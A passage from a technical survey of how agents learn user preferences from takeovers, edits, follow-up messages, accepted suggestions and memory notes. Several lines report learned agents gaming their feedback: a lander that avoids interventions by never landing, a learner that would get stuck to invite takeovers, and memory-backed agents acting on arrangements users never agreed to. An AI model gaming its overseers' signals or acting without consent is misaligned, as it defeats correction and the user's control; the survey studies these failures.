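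If a takeover happens k steps after an action, its penalty of −1 lowers that action's value by γ^k, where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.9, an action ten steps before the takeover gets about −0.35. Discounting spreads the penalty over earlier actions, so there is no need to choose a 15-step window.

The method relies on the user knowing when to step in. Luo and colleagues assume that he takes over with a high probability, such as 95%, whenever

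Q(s, user's action) > Q(s, agent's action) + δ

and with a low probability otherwise. Here Q is the user's own estimate of action values, which can be much better than his driving, just as a poor driver may be a sharp-eyed passenger. Under this assumption they proved that

loss of the learned policy ≤ smaller of (loss from the user's judgement, loss from the user's skill) + δε ÷ (1 − γ)

Each loss is measured against the best possible policy, and ε is how often the learned policy departs from what the user would do or judge best. The corresponding bound for imitation contains only the user's skill. The last term matters because an agent can lose almost δ on every step without provoking a takeover, and with γ = 0.99 those losses can add up to 100δ.

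In simulation, RLIF did very well with incompetent supervisors. On a walking task where a near-optimal policy scores 100, a supervisor who scored only about 20 trained RLIF to 103 and HG-DAgger to 12. When the same supervisor took over at random moments, RLIF reached only 19, so it had been learning from the timing of the takeovers. But these supervisors followed the takeover rule that RLIF assumes, and performance dropped when the researchers gave them worse judgement. A real operator then trained a robot arm to insert a tightly fitting peg with 100% success in 20 minutes, and to unfold a cloth with 95% success after seven rounds.

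### Avoiding takeovers without doing the task

An agent can also avoid takeovers by doing nothing useful. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, trained a simulated lunar lander with a supervisor who stopped it whenever it descended too fast near the ground. The lander trained with RLIF avoided further stops by staying away from the ground, so it never landed.

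Their analysis describes a policy by d(s, a), the share of its time that it spends taking action a in situation s. If φ(s, a) is the chance that the user then intervenes, the policy's rate of takeovers is

sum of d(s, a) × φ(s, a) over all situations and actions

The possible values of d form a polytope, and this sum is linear in d, so the policies with the fewest takeovers make up one of its faces, edges or corners. If the user objects to every action except the best one, only one policy is left, and avoiding takeovers is the same as doing the task well. If he objects only to a single dangerous move, a huge number of policies are left, many of them useless. RLIF in effect picks the most random of the remaining policies.

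Pronovost and colleagues instead pick the one closest to what the agent did before. Their method, RIFT, starts from a prior policy π₀ and maximises the discounted total of

−φ(s, a) − ω × (divergence of the new policy from π₀ in situation s)

where ω is a small constant. They proved that the result never provokes more takeovers than π₀ did, and provokes fewer unless π₀ was already at the minimum. It also copes far better with careless supervision. These are the shares of successful landings when the simulated supervisor pressed the stop button late or failed to press it:

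| Supervisor | RLIF | RIFT |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 62% | 99% |
| 8 steps late | 27% | 100% |
| 32 steps late | 1% | 99% |
| Misses 99% of the steps that call for a stop | 20% | 95% |

RIFT performed less well with unjustified stops. When the supervisor interrupted 99% of otherwise good flights, RIFT landed 61% of the time, about the same as RLIF. No human supervisors took part.

This remedy has a drawback for an agent that is supposed to adapt to its user. The agent keeps its original habits wherever the user says nothing, so a user who puts up with them will never be rid of them. No tie-breaking rule would solve this in general. Pronovost and colleagues proved that if more than one pattern of behaviour avoids takeovers equally well, any fixed way of choosing between them is wrong for some possible set of preferences.

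### Why a user does not step in

Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, model the decision to stay silent as well as the decision to act. A user usually has to step in before seeing what the robot is about to do, so he compares his own action with what he expects from it:

P(takeover) = Φ(Q(s, user's action) − average Q(s, action he expects) − c)

Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half at zero. The number c represents the effort of taking over. A user may therefore let a poor action pass because he expected a better one, or because stopping it was too much trouble.

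Effort changes how much silence is worth as evidence. Suppose a robot's action is equally likely to be fine (as good as the user's own) or poor (1.5 points worse), and the user foresees it correctly. The formula then gives:

| Effort c | Probability the action was fine, if he does nothing | Probability it was poor, if he takes over |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 81% |
| 3 | 52% | 98% |

When taking over is hard, a takeover is strong evidence that the user objected to the action, but the absence of one is almost no evidence that the user approved. A designer who wants to learn from the absence of takeovers should make taking over easy.

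MILE trains two neural networks together, one for the policy and one for the user's expectations of the robot, to reproduce when the user took over and what they did. Trained this way, a robot arm learned to fit a block through a matching hole 80% of the time after four rounds of three attempts. In a separate study with ten people, the model predicted takeovers better than a plain neural network and better than always guessing that none would happen.

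The model assumes that people's expectations of the robot are accurate. That suits the participants, who had watched the robot make three attempts beforehand, but a new owner would often expect the wrong thing. Korkmaz and Bıyık also point out that their model considers only the present situation, whereas a person may wait to see whether the robot corrects itself.

### When people actually take over

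RLIF and MILE both compare a single action by the agent with a better one. In *How to Guide Your Learner*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023) derived a similar rule for good teaching, that the expert should step in only when the gap in action value exceeds a threshold. But they built a system to apply the rule automatically, because they considered the timing of human interventions too random to rely on.

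In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) examined how people choose when to take over. Eight people who knew how to control robots remotely supervised a simulated arm while it learned three manipulation tasks, for a total of 24 training runs and about 200,000 steps. The researchers separately trained a reference policy for each task and used its values to score the robot's and the people's actions.

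The robot's individual actions were about equally good, relative to the best available action, whether or not the person took over. The difference was in progress, which is the change in the situation's value V\* over the last k steps. People took over after V\* had levelled off or fallen. This pattern held for every participant and every task.

Single actions may predict so little because one wasted step barely affects the value. The robot earned a reward only for finishing, so V\* is roughly γ raised to the number of steps left. With γ = 0.99, a wasted step leaves the value 1% lower than a good step would have, which nobody would notice. After twenty wasted steps in a row, the value is 18% lower than it would have been with good play, and the robot is visibly stuck.

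The researchers briefed participants on when to intervene and describe them as stepping in when the robot was failing or making too little progress. If the briefing used similar words, it would have encouraged the pattern in this finding.

Teegavarapu and colleagues turned the finding into a model of a supervisor:

P(takeover) = α if V\*(now) − V\*(k steps ago) < δ, and β otherwise

They fitted the window k and the threshold δ to the human data, with one setting for all tasks and people. On data held back from the fitting, it predicted takeovers better than the alternatives:

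| Rule for predicting a takeover | Share of predictions that were right | Share of takeovers predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Random, at the human rate | 8% | 8% |
| The current action is poor | 11% | 45% |
| Progress has stalled | 18% | 61% |

The progress rule is the best of the three, but people let the robot continue at more than four-fifths of the moments the rule flagged. People therefore often didn't intervene when the robot stalled, even though supervising it was their only task.

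The model is meant for testing algorithms, where getting each moment right matters less. Four people supervised robots learning with six algorithms on two tasks, for 48 runs, and the researchers ranked the algorithms by final success. Simulated supervisors that followed the progress rule produced the same ranking. Simulated supervisors that reacted to single poor actions produced a different one and were too favourable to HG-DAgger. A random ordering of six algorithms would match the human ranking once in 720 tries, so the result is encouraging, although two of the six were versions of the same method and a different four people might have produced a different ranking. The rule also needs V\*, which researchers have only for tasks that a robot can already do.

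### Corrections that don't help

The same data cast doubt on the inequality that ranks the user's action above every other. On average, an action taken during a takeover implied 3.16 times as many steps to the goal as the best action, compared with 1.91 times for human demonstrations. About 30% of takeovers left the robot further from the goal than before. Depending on the participant, the human's action was better than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of corrections. The robots' final policies generally chose higher-valued actions than the people had.

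These scores measure speed, however, and a user may care about something else. Teegavarapu and colleagues think much of the gap between people and the final policies arose because people had different solutions in mind, such as grasping an object from the left or from the right. That difference is noise if the robot only has to finish the job, but if it is learning one person's preferences, the side that person chooses may be what it should learn.

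Their learning method, also called Q-OIL, uses takeovers as hints about what to try. It gives a bonus to every step on which the person is in control and keeps two estimates of action value:

task value = reward + γ × task value of the next step

optimistic value = reward + bonus + γ × task value of the next step

The robot favours actions with a high optimistic value, so it tries what people showed it. If it used a single value estimate, the bonus for those actions would also raise the value of the actions before them. With a bonus of 0.5 and a γ of 0.9, the action that provoked a takeover would gain 0.45, and the robot would learn to get stuck so that someone would take over. As takeovers become rare, the bonus matters less, and the robot can settle on actions better than the corrections.

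In one test, a two-armed robot had to push a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack. It succeeded in 50% of 30 trials with Q-OIL, and never with the same learner without the bonus. The *intervention rate*, the share of operating time the user spends overriding the agent, was 18% during training with the bonus and 25% without it. Q-OIL can learn faster from a person's takeovers, but it cannot work out from them what the person wants done. Unlike RLIF, it needs a separate reward for completing the task.

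### Late takeovers

A takeover can also come well after the mistake. Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026) list several reasons in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*. The supervisor may be distracted, the errors may become visible only as they add up, or he may be waiting to see whether the agent recovers. He may also trust the agent more as it improves and watch it less closely. (The virtual dog's trainers did nearly the reverse and were stricter with a good dog than with a bad one.) In Zhu, Meger and Dudek's experiments, supervisors often took over late even though no one had asked them to delay.

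If a robot drifts off its path and the user grabs it just before it hits a tree, it learns how to avoid trees but not how to stay on the path. Marking a longer stretch as bad would catch the original mistake, but it would also condemn harmless actions along the way. Zhu and colleagues assume that the user takes over when

sum of the costs of the last w steps > α

and that α is higher when he is distracted. It follows that a stretch which provoked a takeover at one level of α was worse than any stretch left alone at the same or a lower level. The opposite comparison fails, because something that a watchful user stops may be better than something a distracted user lets pass. The learner fits its cost function to the valid comparisons with the Bradley-Terry model. In simulated driving this led to fewer crashes than methods that ignore delay, but the supervisor has to report afterwards how late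 he was, so the method is no longer noninvasive.

The delay is difficult to measure without asking. When a car requests a takeover, researchers can time the driver from the request. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) points out that many takeovers that drivers initiate have no such starting point. According to reviews it cites, the most promising models describe drivers as accumulating evidence until they act, which would fit the slow build-up in the robot study.

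In a simulation in *RoG-DAgger* (2026), making an automated expert wait 0.3 seconds longer before taking over from a learning driver raised the collision rate from 11.1% to 28.0%. A learner that scored the expert's actions by their outcome would attribute to the expert some crashes caused by mistakes made before the takeover.

### What silence can mean

A user who does nothing may have any of several reasons, and they justify different conclusions:

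| Why the user did nothing | What the agent may conclude |
|---|---|
| He likes the action | Its value is high |
| He can live with it | Its value is at least B |
| Stopping it is too much trouble | It is probably not much worse than his own choice |
| He is not watching | Nothing |
| He has not reacted yet | Nothing until a little later |
| He doesn't know he may object | Nothing, however often it happens |

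Repetition helps with some of these problems, such as intermittent inattention, but not others. Suppose a user stops 80% of the bad actions he sees and never stops a good one, and the agent starts out 50% sure that an action is good. If he always watches, one occasion without a takeover raises the agent's confidence to 83%. If he watches only a tenth of the time, one such occasion raises it to just 52%, but ten separate ones raise it to 70%.

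A user who doesn't know they may object will stay silent on every trip, so repeated silence can't rule this explanation out. If there is a 25% chance that the user would never take over whatever happened, the agent can never become more than 80% sure that they approve of its action, even after a thousand silent trips. A single takeover, in any situation, removes that possibility. An agent can therefore reasonably learn more from the silence of a user who has overruled it before than from that of a user who never has.

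Even when a user is watching, knows he can object and could easily do so, the fact that he doesn't shows only that the action was good enough. If the agent takes the motorway on Monday and the coast road on Tuesday and he objects to neither, it learns that he tolerates both. It has to offer him a choice between them to learn which he prefers.

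## How do language-model agents learn from edits and follow-up messages?

Someone who asks a language model to draft an email usually has to send the result, so he has a reason to edit it properly. If the draft is too chatty, he rewrites it, and if it misses the point, he says so and asks again. The system then has its own draft, his reaction and often the version he wanted. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with hiring people to compare pairs of answers, which costs money and needs quality checks.

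Edits and follow-up messages are harder to interpret than a choice between two routes. In *Promptile*, Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 1,445 work prompts from nine experienced ChatGPT users and found that a preference in a follow-up often made sense only alongside the answer it referred to. A request to make something simple enough for a primary school pupil could reflect the user's general taste or apply only to a single worksheet. Text also has no short list of features that a program could weight, as it can weight a route's minutes and turns. Most of the methods below therefore change the agent's policy without first fitting a numeric value function.

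### A written description of the user's taste

Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, keep the language model fixed and have it describe the user's preferences in words. Their algorithm, CIPHER, works as follows:

  1. Find the past requests most similar to the new one and retrieve the description stored with each.
  2. Have the language model merge these into one description, such as "bullet points, brief".
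  3. Generate a draft with that description in the prompt, and let the user edit it.
  4. If he changed very little, store the same description with this request. Otherwise, ask the model what preference would explain the edits, and store its answer.

Retrieving similar requests lets the agent write informally to the user's family and formally to his colleagues. The user can also read and correct the description, which resembles instructions he might have given at the start but didn't have to write.

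Gao and colleagues tested CIPHER by having GPT-4 play a user with hidden preferences that depended on the type of document. Across 200 rounds each of summarising and email writing, CIPHER needed less editing than the methods they compared it with. When the researchers told GPT-4 to edit each draft, it changed even drafts that already met the preference, so they had it decide first whether any edit was necessary.

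*Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples* (2025) questions this benchmark, reporting that a better description of the user's preferences led only weakly to better writing. It attributes this to the metrics, the editing process and the preferences themselves. Its method instead infers preferences from samples of the user's own writing. This works for people who already have samples, such as old emails, but *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (2026) notes that making people write summaries from scratch to help the learner would probably worsen their experience. Edits avoid this problem because users make them anyway.

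### Three ways to learn from one edit

Misra and colleagues train the model itself. They start from a log of requests x, drafts y and edited texts y′, and observe that each edit provides three kinds of feedback. The edited text is an example to copy. It is also preferable to the draft, since the user chose to make the change. Finally, the size of the edit is a penalty on the draft, measured by *edit distance*, the smallest number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn the draft into the edited text.

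Let π be the policy in training and π₀ the model that wrote the drafts. The three objectives are then:

  - **Copy the edit.** Maximise the average of log π(y′ | x).
  - **Prefer the edit.** Maximise the average of log σ(β × [log (π(y′ | x) ÷ π₀(y′ | x)) − log (π(y | x) ÷ π₀(y | x))]).
  - **Predict the cost.** Fit a function f(x, y) to the observed edit distances by least squares, then find the policy that minimises the average of f(x, y) + β × log (π(y | x) ÷ π₀(y | x)).

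Here σ is the logistic curve used earlier to turn a cost difference between two routes into a probability, and β controls how the policy trades improvement against staying close to π₀. The second objective is called *direct preference optimisation*, or DPO. When training starts, π equals π₀, so the quantity inside the logarithm is 50%. If β is 1 and training doubles the probability of the edited text while halving that of the draft, this quantity rises to σ(log 4) = 80%.

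Only the third method fits an explicit value function. Once trained, f can score any draft by predicting how much the user would change, so lower scores are better. In DPO, the score is implicit in the policy as β × log(π ÷ π₀), and copying uses no score.

To compare the methods mathematically, Misra and colleagues assume that users edit in a certain way. Let π\* be the best policy, the one that minimises expected edit cost plus the penalty for moving away from π₀. Then for any two texts,

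(chance he turns y into y′) ÷ (chance he turns y′ into y) = π\*(y′ | x) ÷ π\*(y | x)

If the best policy would write y′ four times as often as y, the user is assumed to be four times as likely to change y to y′ as to change y′ to y. His edits then follow the logistic choice model, with edit cost in place of route cost. The assumption is a little odd because it requires him to sometimes replace a better text with a worse one. A user who always shortens long emails and never lengthens short ones violates it, unless the best policy never writes a long one.

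A further assumption is that the user turns any draft into the best possible text with probability at least γ. The user's edits then close at least a fraction γ of the gap between the drafts and the best policy, much as each correction in coactive learning closes a fraction α of the shortfall.

The proofs show that each method has a different weakness. Copying can leave an error proportional to (1 − γ) × (distance between π₀ and π\*), which no amount of data removes, because the model learns to write texts that the user had only partly repaired. The factor 1 − γ is 0.1 when γ is 0.9 and 0.8 when γ is 0.2. DPO avoids this permanent error, but it needs far more data if the logged texts provide little information about other texts the new policy might write. Learning the cost also avoids the permanent error. It does best when, as with the Route Advisor, the drafts already include good texts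 and the cost is a simple function, such as a weighted sum of a few features.

For the experiments, a language model again played the user. A thorough editor fixed everything that conflicted with his preferences, and a partial editor fixed only some of it each time. The researchers trained on 20,000 summaries and 10,000 emails for each editor, then tested every policy on the thorough one for 200 rounds. They also tried two combinations. An *early ensemble* trains one policy on the copying and DPO objectives together. A *late ensemble* trains several policies and picks one per round, choosing the lowest value of

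average edit cost so far − a × √(log t ÷ N)

where t is the round, N is how often it has used that policy, and a is a constant. The subtraction gives rarely used policies another chance. The table shows edit distance as a share of the draft's length:

| Method | Summaries, thorough | Summaries, partial | Emails, thorough | Emails, partial | Largest gap to the best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
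| No training | 0.946 | 0.945 | 0.511 | 0.492 | 0.736 |
| Copying | 0.538 | 0.930 | 0.416 | 0.454 | 0.577 |
| DPO | 1.079 | 0.827 | 0.337 | 0.337 | 0.870 |
| Early ensemble | 0.209 | 0.359 | 0.344 | 0.486 | 0.161 |
| Late ensemble | 0.277 | 0.440 | 0.420 | 0.374 | 0.159 |

Copying did worse when it learned from the partial editor, as the theory predicts. The late ensemble had the smallest worst-case gap, but its lead over the early ensemble is far too small to be meaningful, and it did not come first for any combination of task and editor. Its advantage is that it avoids very bad results, such as DPO's summaries, which took more edits than they had tokens. The experiment did not include the cost method because it was hard to implement, so there is no result for the one approach with an explicit value function.

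Edit distance is also a crude measure of what a user cares about. Deleting a stray "not" changes only one token but may matter more than rewriting a paragraph. A draft the user leaves unedited counts as perfect, even if the user abandoned it and phoned the recipient instead.

### Comparing an answer with what the model would have said

Often the user doesn't edit the answer but complains about it. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, exploit the fact that a language model can usually improve its answer once it has the complaint. They put the complaint into the prompt alongside the original request, and check how probable each token of the original answer would then have been. The learning signal for a token is

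log (probability with the complaint in the prompt ÷ probability without it)

In one of their examples, a user asks whether water is wet and tells the model to answer with YES or NO. The model replies "YES, water is wet", and the user objects that he had said YES or NO only. Made-up probabilities show how the signal separates the good part of the answer from the bad:

| Token | Without the complaint | With the complaint | Signal |
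|---|---|---|---|
| YES | 0.80 | 0.88 | +0.1 |
| The comma | 0.60 | 0.03 | −3.0 |
| water | 0.70 | 0.35 | −0.7 |

Training then makes tokens with a positive signal more likely and those with a negative signal less likely. The comma gets most of the negative signal because the answer should have stopped there. "Water" gets less because the model computes its probability given "YES,", and something has to follow a comma.

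Kleine Buening and colleagues call the signal an advantage, and it enters the update much as the trainer's number does in COACH, except that the user supplies only a sentence and the model computes the numbers. Under idealised assumptions about users and models, the signals for a whole answer add up to the user's hidden reward for it minus a normalising term, so training would implicitly maximise that reward. The method changes the policy directly and does not store the reward as a separate function.

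Unlike most work in this area, the main experiment used real people's messages. The researchers trained several models on 14,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs, which others had selected because they contained signs of feedback. They also tried 14,000 conversations picked at random. These are the scores for Qwen3-8B, a small open model:

| Test | Before | Selected conversations | Random conversations |
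|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (open-ended answers) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| ArenaHard-v2 (creative writing) | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| ArenaHard-v2 (maths and coding) | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |

The gains are modest, but they are unlikely to come from imitating the logged answers. When the researchers trained a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, to copy those answers, its AlpacaEval score fell from 37.9 to 18.9. Learning from the follow-ups instead raised the score to 46.1, though the model's score on maths and coding fell slightly.

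These tests measure what people in general want from an answer. To study individual taste, Kleine Buening and colleagues used simulated users. With one who liked concise, casual answers for beginners, the trained model beat the original in over 85% of comparisons after 50 interactions and over 95% after 200. When the user's taste reversed after 250 interactions, the model adapted to the new taste. However, the same model played the user and judged the answers, so the user's complaints were probably unusually easy to learn from.

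Some follow-up messages aren't feedback on the agent's work. If a user gets an email draft and then asks for 27 × 4, the question barely changes the probability the model assigns to any token in the draft, so the model learns almost nothing from it. It is harder to tell how widely a relevant message applies. A user who asks for a more formal version of one email may want formality in all his work emails or only in that one, and the signal is the same in both cases.

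### Separating requirements from refinements

SLIFT, a method that Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) describe in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, tries to decide how widely each piece of feedback should apply. It splits a message into its separate points and compares each with the original request:

  - A *Fix* is something every fully correct answer to the request would have to satisfy, such as a factual correction.
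  - A *Spec* is something that some correct answers satisfy and others don't, such as using a kitchen analogy.
  - A *Null* gives no reliable direction for improving the answer, such as a separate request for a poem.

By this test, the complaint about YES or NO is a Fix because the user had already set that limit in the request. The formality request is a Spec unless the user had already asked for a formal email.

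SLIFT then trains two small add-ons to the same language model. The Generalist learns the Fixes with the method of Kleine Buening and colleagues, which makes them part of its default behaviour. The Specialist takes the request and the Generalist's answer as input, and either keeps the answer or outputs the changes to make. It uses the Specs to learn when a refinement is worth making. Neither add-on learns from the Nulls.

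On MemoryBench, a test with simulated feedback, this raised Qwen3-8B's average score from 49.17 to 55.85. The Generalist alone reached 51.88, and learning from whole follow-up messages reached 49.56. The Specialist also had to learn when to leave an answer unchanged. When Li and colleagues trained it only on cases that needed a change, another model's score for following instructions fell from 69.7% to 57.6%, presumably because the Specialist kept changing answers that already met the instructions.

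Most personal taste should fall under the Specs, which made up about half of the points in the simulated feedback and 43% in the real feedback. But the experiments pooled feedback from many conversations, so the Specialist learned which refinements usually suit a given kind of request rather than what a particular person likes.

Li and colleagues also compared feedback from simulated and real users. A language model rated whether the first piece of feedback on each task was relevant, identified a problem, was specific and could be acted on. Feedback met all four conditions in 97.0% of tasks with simulated users and 50.4% with real ones. Matching the types of task narrowed the difference only slightly, to 96.7% against 54.0%. Consistent with this, SLIFT gained less from real feedback on the closest equivalent test, where its win rate against the logged answers rose by only about one percentage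 point for the larger of the two models. Methods that learn quickly from simulated users will probably learn more slowly from people.

### Steering a frozen model

*UPSHIFT* (Wang, Lizhanhao and colleagues, 2026) personalises a model without retraining it or adding anything about the user to its prompt. As a language model writes, it represents the text internally as long lists of numbers. For each of the user's past conversations, UPSHIFT subtracts the list for the first answer from the list for a later answer that followed the user's feedback. It averages these differences to get one direction, v, and adds a small multiple of v to the model's internal numbers whenever the model answers that user again.

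The method rests on a premise about satisfaction, R, which only the user can judge:

average of [R(answer after feedback) − R(answer before feedback)] > 0

Feedback need not improve every answer, as long as it improves them on average. For the direction to capture the user's taste, the changes he wants must also recur while everything else varies. Suppose, to simplify, that one internal number represents brevity and a second represents how much the answer is about tax. Three conversations change them by (3, 5), (2, −4) and (4, −1). The average change is (3, 0), which keeps the taste for brevity, while the changes in tax content cancel out. If all three conversations had drifted towards tax, the direction would have included that too.

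Wang and colleagues tested this with 40 simulated users, each based on a LinkedIn profile and 60 conversations. A judge model with access to the profile then compared answers on new topics. The best version raised the average Elo rating, the scale used to rank chess players, from 1364.0 to 1605.2 with Qwen3-8B and from 1341.9 to 1591.8 with Qwen3-32B. By the usual Elo formula, the steered model would win about 80% of comparisons with the unsteered one in either case.

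Much of that gain may not come from personalization. In a check on five users, a user's own direction beat other users' directions by 32 to 105 points, or a win rate of about 55% to 65%. Other users' directions seem to have helped too, perhaps because most of the simulated users wanted similar improvements.

A single direction also works poorly for someone who wants short messages for friends and long reports for his manager, because averaging blends the two. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and cite *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (Subbiah, Hall and McKeown, 2026) on the wider difficulty of applying such directions to new tasks and combining several traits. CIPHER's retrieval step is better suited to preferences that vary with the recipient.

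### Accepted and rejected suggestions

Coding tools collect a simpler signal in enormous quantities. Cursor, a code editor, has a feature called Tab that predicts the programmer's next change and displays it in grey, and he presses the Tab key to accept it. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how the company trains on these responses. In their simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns a reward of 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25 and showing nothing earns 0. If the programmer would accept a suggestion with probability p, showing it earns on average

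0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model should show it only if p is above 25%. More generally, a reward of a for acceptance and a penalty of b for rejection give a threshold of b ÷ (a + b). Cursor's example treats one accepted suggestion as making up for three rejected ones. The reward it really uses is more complicated, and also takes account of the suggestion's size.

According to Jackson and colleagues, GitHub Copilot in 2022 used a separate logistic model to decide whether to show a suggestion. The model calculated a score from 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, and Copilot showed nothing if the score was below 15%. Jackson and colleagues guess that the score estimated how likely the user was to accept the suggestion. If so, Copilot had an explicit function for rating its options, whereas Cursor trains the policy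 itself to show nothing when it should.

After this training, Tab made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If users spent as much time in the editor as before, they accepted about the same number of suggestions (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so the model had mainly stopped showing suggestions they would have rejected.

Cursor pools everyone's responses, so it does not learn how an individual programmer weighs help against distraction. The company sets that trade-off in the reward. Someone who hates interruptions might prefer a threshold of 50%, but rejecting more suggestions would only slightly change the model everyone shares.

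The tool also needs a rule for what counts as a rejection. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, which describes an open reconstruction of Cursor's training loop, counts a suggestion as rejected if the programmer makes another edit or doesn't press Tab within ten seconds. A good suggestion is therefore counted as rejected if the programmer spends 11 seconds reading it. Doing nothing counts against the agent here, although it counted in the agent's favour in the driving methods. Both conventions make sense, because a car keeps going unless someone stops it, whereas a programmer has to act to accept a suggestion.

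Cursor has extended the approach to Composer, an agent that carries out whole coding tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that Cursor can release a new version, trained on users' latest responses, about every five hours. In a comparison on live users, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. These improvements are small, but they were measured while people did their own work. Whether an edit stays in the code is also probably a better sign of its value than whether someone accepted it at a glance.

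### Explicit scores and direct changes to the policy

The methods differ in what they keep from a user's reaction, and few of them keep a value function:

| Method | What the feedback changes | Explicit numeric value function? |
|---|---|---|
| CIPHER | A written description in the prompt | No |
| Copying edits | The policy | No |
| DPO on edits | The policy | Only implicit in its probabilities |
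| Learning the edit cost | A cost function, then the policy | Yes |
| Learning from follow-ups, including SLIFT | The policy | No |
| UPSHIFT | The policy's internal numbers as it writes | No |
| Copilot's filter | An acceptance score | Yes, if it predicts acceptance |
| Cursor Tab | The policy | No, since the company sets the reward |

Changing the policy directly avoids scoring every possible email. But a separate value function would let the agent compare drafts from several sources, and the user's preferences would survive a change of model, whereas UPSHIFT's directions may need re-estimating. CIPHER's descriptions should carry over more easily, but the agent can't tell from them how much brevity matters when it conflicts with politeness.

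### What memory systems store

Many assistants learn mainly by writing notes about the user and retrieving them later. These notes can record a preference that the user never expressed. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when an assistant proposes a standing arrangement, such as declining all future sales pitches without asking the user, and the user either agrees or just carries on with the conversation.

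Users rarely agree explicitly to an assistant's proposals. In a sample of WildChat conversations, Chen and colleagues found 395 proposals by the assistant about how it would proceed. Users explicitly accepted 7.3% of them and accepted another 2.0% with limits. They implicitly accepted 41.3% by going along with the activity, and neither acknowledged nor built on 24.3%. They revised or rejected the rest.

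For a controlled test, the researchers took 40 artificial conversations in which the user had explicitly accepted a proposal, and changed only his reply. In one, the assistant offers to register him for in-person sessions. The original reply is "Yes, exactly. Always do that for me." The new one is "Email me the schedule and the address." This goes along with the present registration but says nothing about future ones. The researchers then checked what three memory systems had stored. The figures are the shares of retained memories that recorded the proposal as a general preference of the user:

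| Memory system | Explicit acceptance | Implicit acceptance | Proposal not taken up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 0.83 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| MemOS | 0.57 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| LangMem | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.30 |

The average of 0.35 for implicit acceptance describes none of the systems well. Mem0 and MemOS seldom turned a user's cooperation into a general preference, while LangMem did so in 79% of the memories it kept. LangMem did this at nearly the same rate when the user had not taken up the assistant's proposal, so its memories reflected what the assistant suggested more than how the user responded.

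The agents' later actions were also similar after implicit acceptance and after no uptake. Averaged over these three systems and an agent with the full conversation history, agents carried out the proposed arrangement without asking in 31% of cases in both conditions, compared with 43% after explicit acceptance. Each condition had only 40 later events, so the study could have missed small differences. Chen and colleagues don't call every action taken without asking a mistake, because it's unclear how much a user agrees to by going along with something once.

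Even a correct note about a user's preference may not justify an action. For example, a user's dislike of sales pitches does not authorise the assistant to decline them for him. Chen and colleagues propose keeping a separate record of who suggested each arrangement, whether the user accepted it and where it applies, and checking this record before any consequential action. They tested this on pairs of conversations. In one conversation the user explicitly accepted a proposal, so the agent should act, and in the other he ignored it, so the agent should ask. With the memory system LangMem, the share of pairs in which the agent got both right rose from 17% to 36% with one language model and from 21% to 51% with another.

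## Could users state their preferences in advance instead?

The methods described so far infer preferences from the user's reactions after the agent acts. With explicit specification, the user states preferences beforehand, as a reward function, a numeric measurement of what the user values, or a written instruction to a language model.

### One skill, four drivers

If legal options and preferences can be kept separate, a designer should be able to change an agent's character by changing only its reward function. Shapiro and Langley tested this in Icarus by training the freeway driving program described earlier with four different reward functions. The agent drove on a simulated three-lane loop with several hundred other cars that followed fixed rules.

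| Driver | What its reward function contains |
|---|---|
| Airport | A penalty for departing from the target speed |
| Safe | A penalty for short times to impact with the cars ahead and behind |
| Goldfish | A penalty for speeding up, slowing down or changing lanes, as if a fishbowl were on board |
| Reckless | A reward for near misses and a penalty for departing from the target speed |

Each driver learned by trial and error which options earned the most reward in the long run. A standard method for this, SARSA, adjusts the value of an action after every step:

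Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η × [r + γ × Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward just received, η is a small step size, and s′ and a′ are the next situation and action. The Icarus version, SHARSHA, makes this adjustment at every level of the skill hierarchy. When the car brakes behind a slower vehicle, SHARSHA updates the values of both braking and the larger plan for avoiding trouble ahead.

The result was four clearly different drivers. The safe driver left the largest gap to the car in front, and the goldfish driver cut in on faster cars least often. The reckless driver sought out near misses, as far as the program's emergency braking allowed.

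Some of the behaviour was harder to predict from the reward functions. The safe driver strayed furthest from its target speed, which its reward function didn't include. The goldfish driver followed other cars most closely. Shapiro and Gervasio call this a cruise control effect, because a driver that resists changing speed tends to get close to the car ahead. Someone with a fishbowl on his lap would probably not want that, but he could easily have approved the reward function without predicting it.

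This is good evidence that a few terms in a reward function can produce very different behaviour from the same skill. But the four drivers are caricatures and none of them carried a passenger, so the experiment doesn't show that a real user could write the function that gives him the ride he wants.

A stated reward function is also useful only if the agent can learn from it in a reasonable time. *Using background knowledge to speed reinforcement learning in physical agents* (2001), a predecessor to *Separating Skills from Preference*, addresses this point. It treats an Icarus program as an approximately correct theory of how to behave, with some options left open. The researchers gave the same reward function to two agents, one using the structured, hand-written program and the other using a much larger flat version that allowed every action everywhere.

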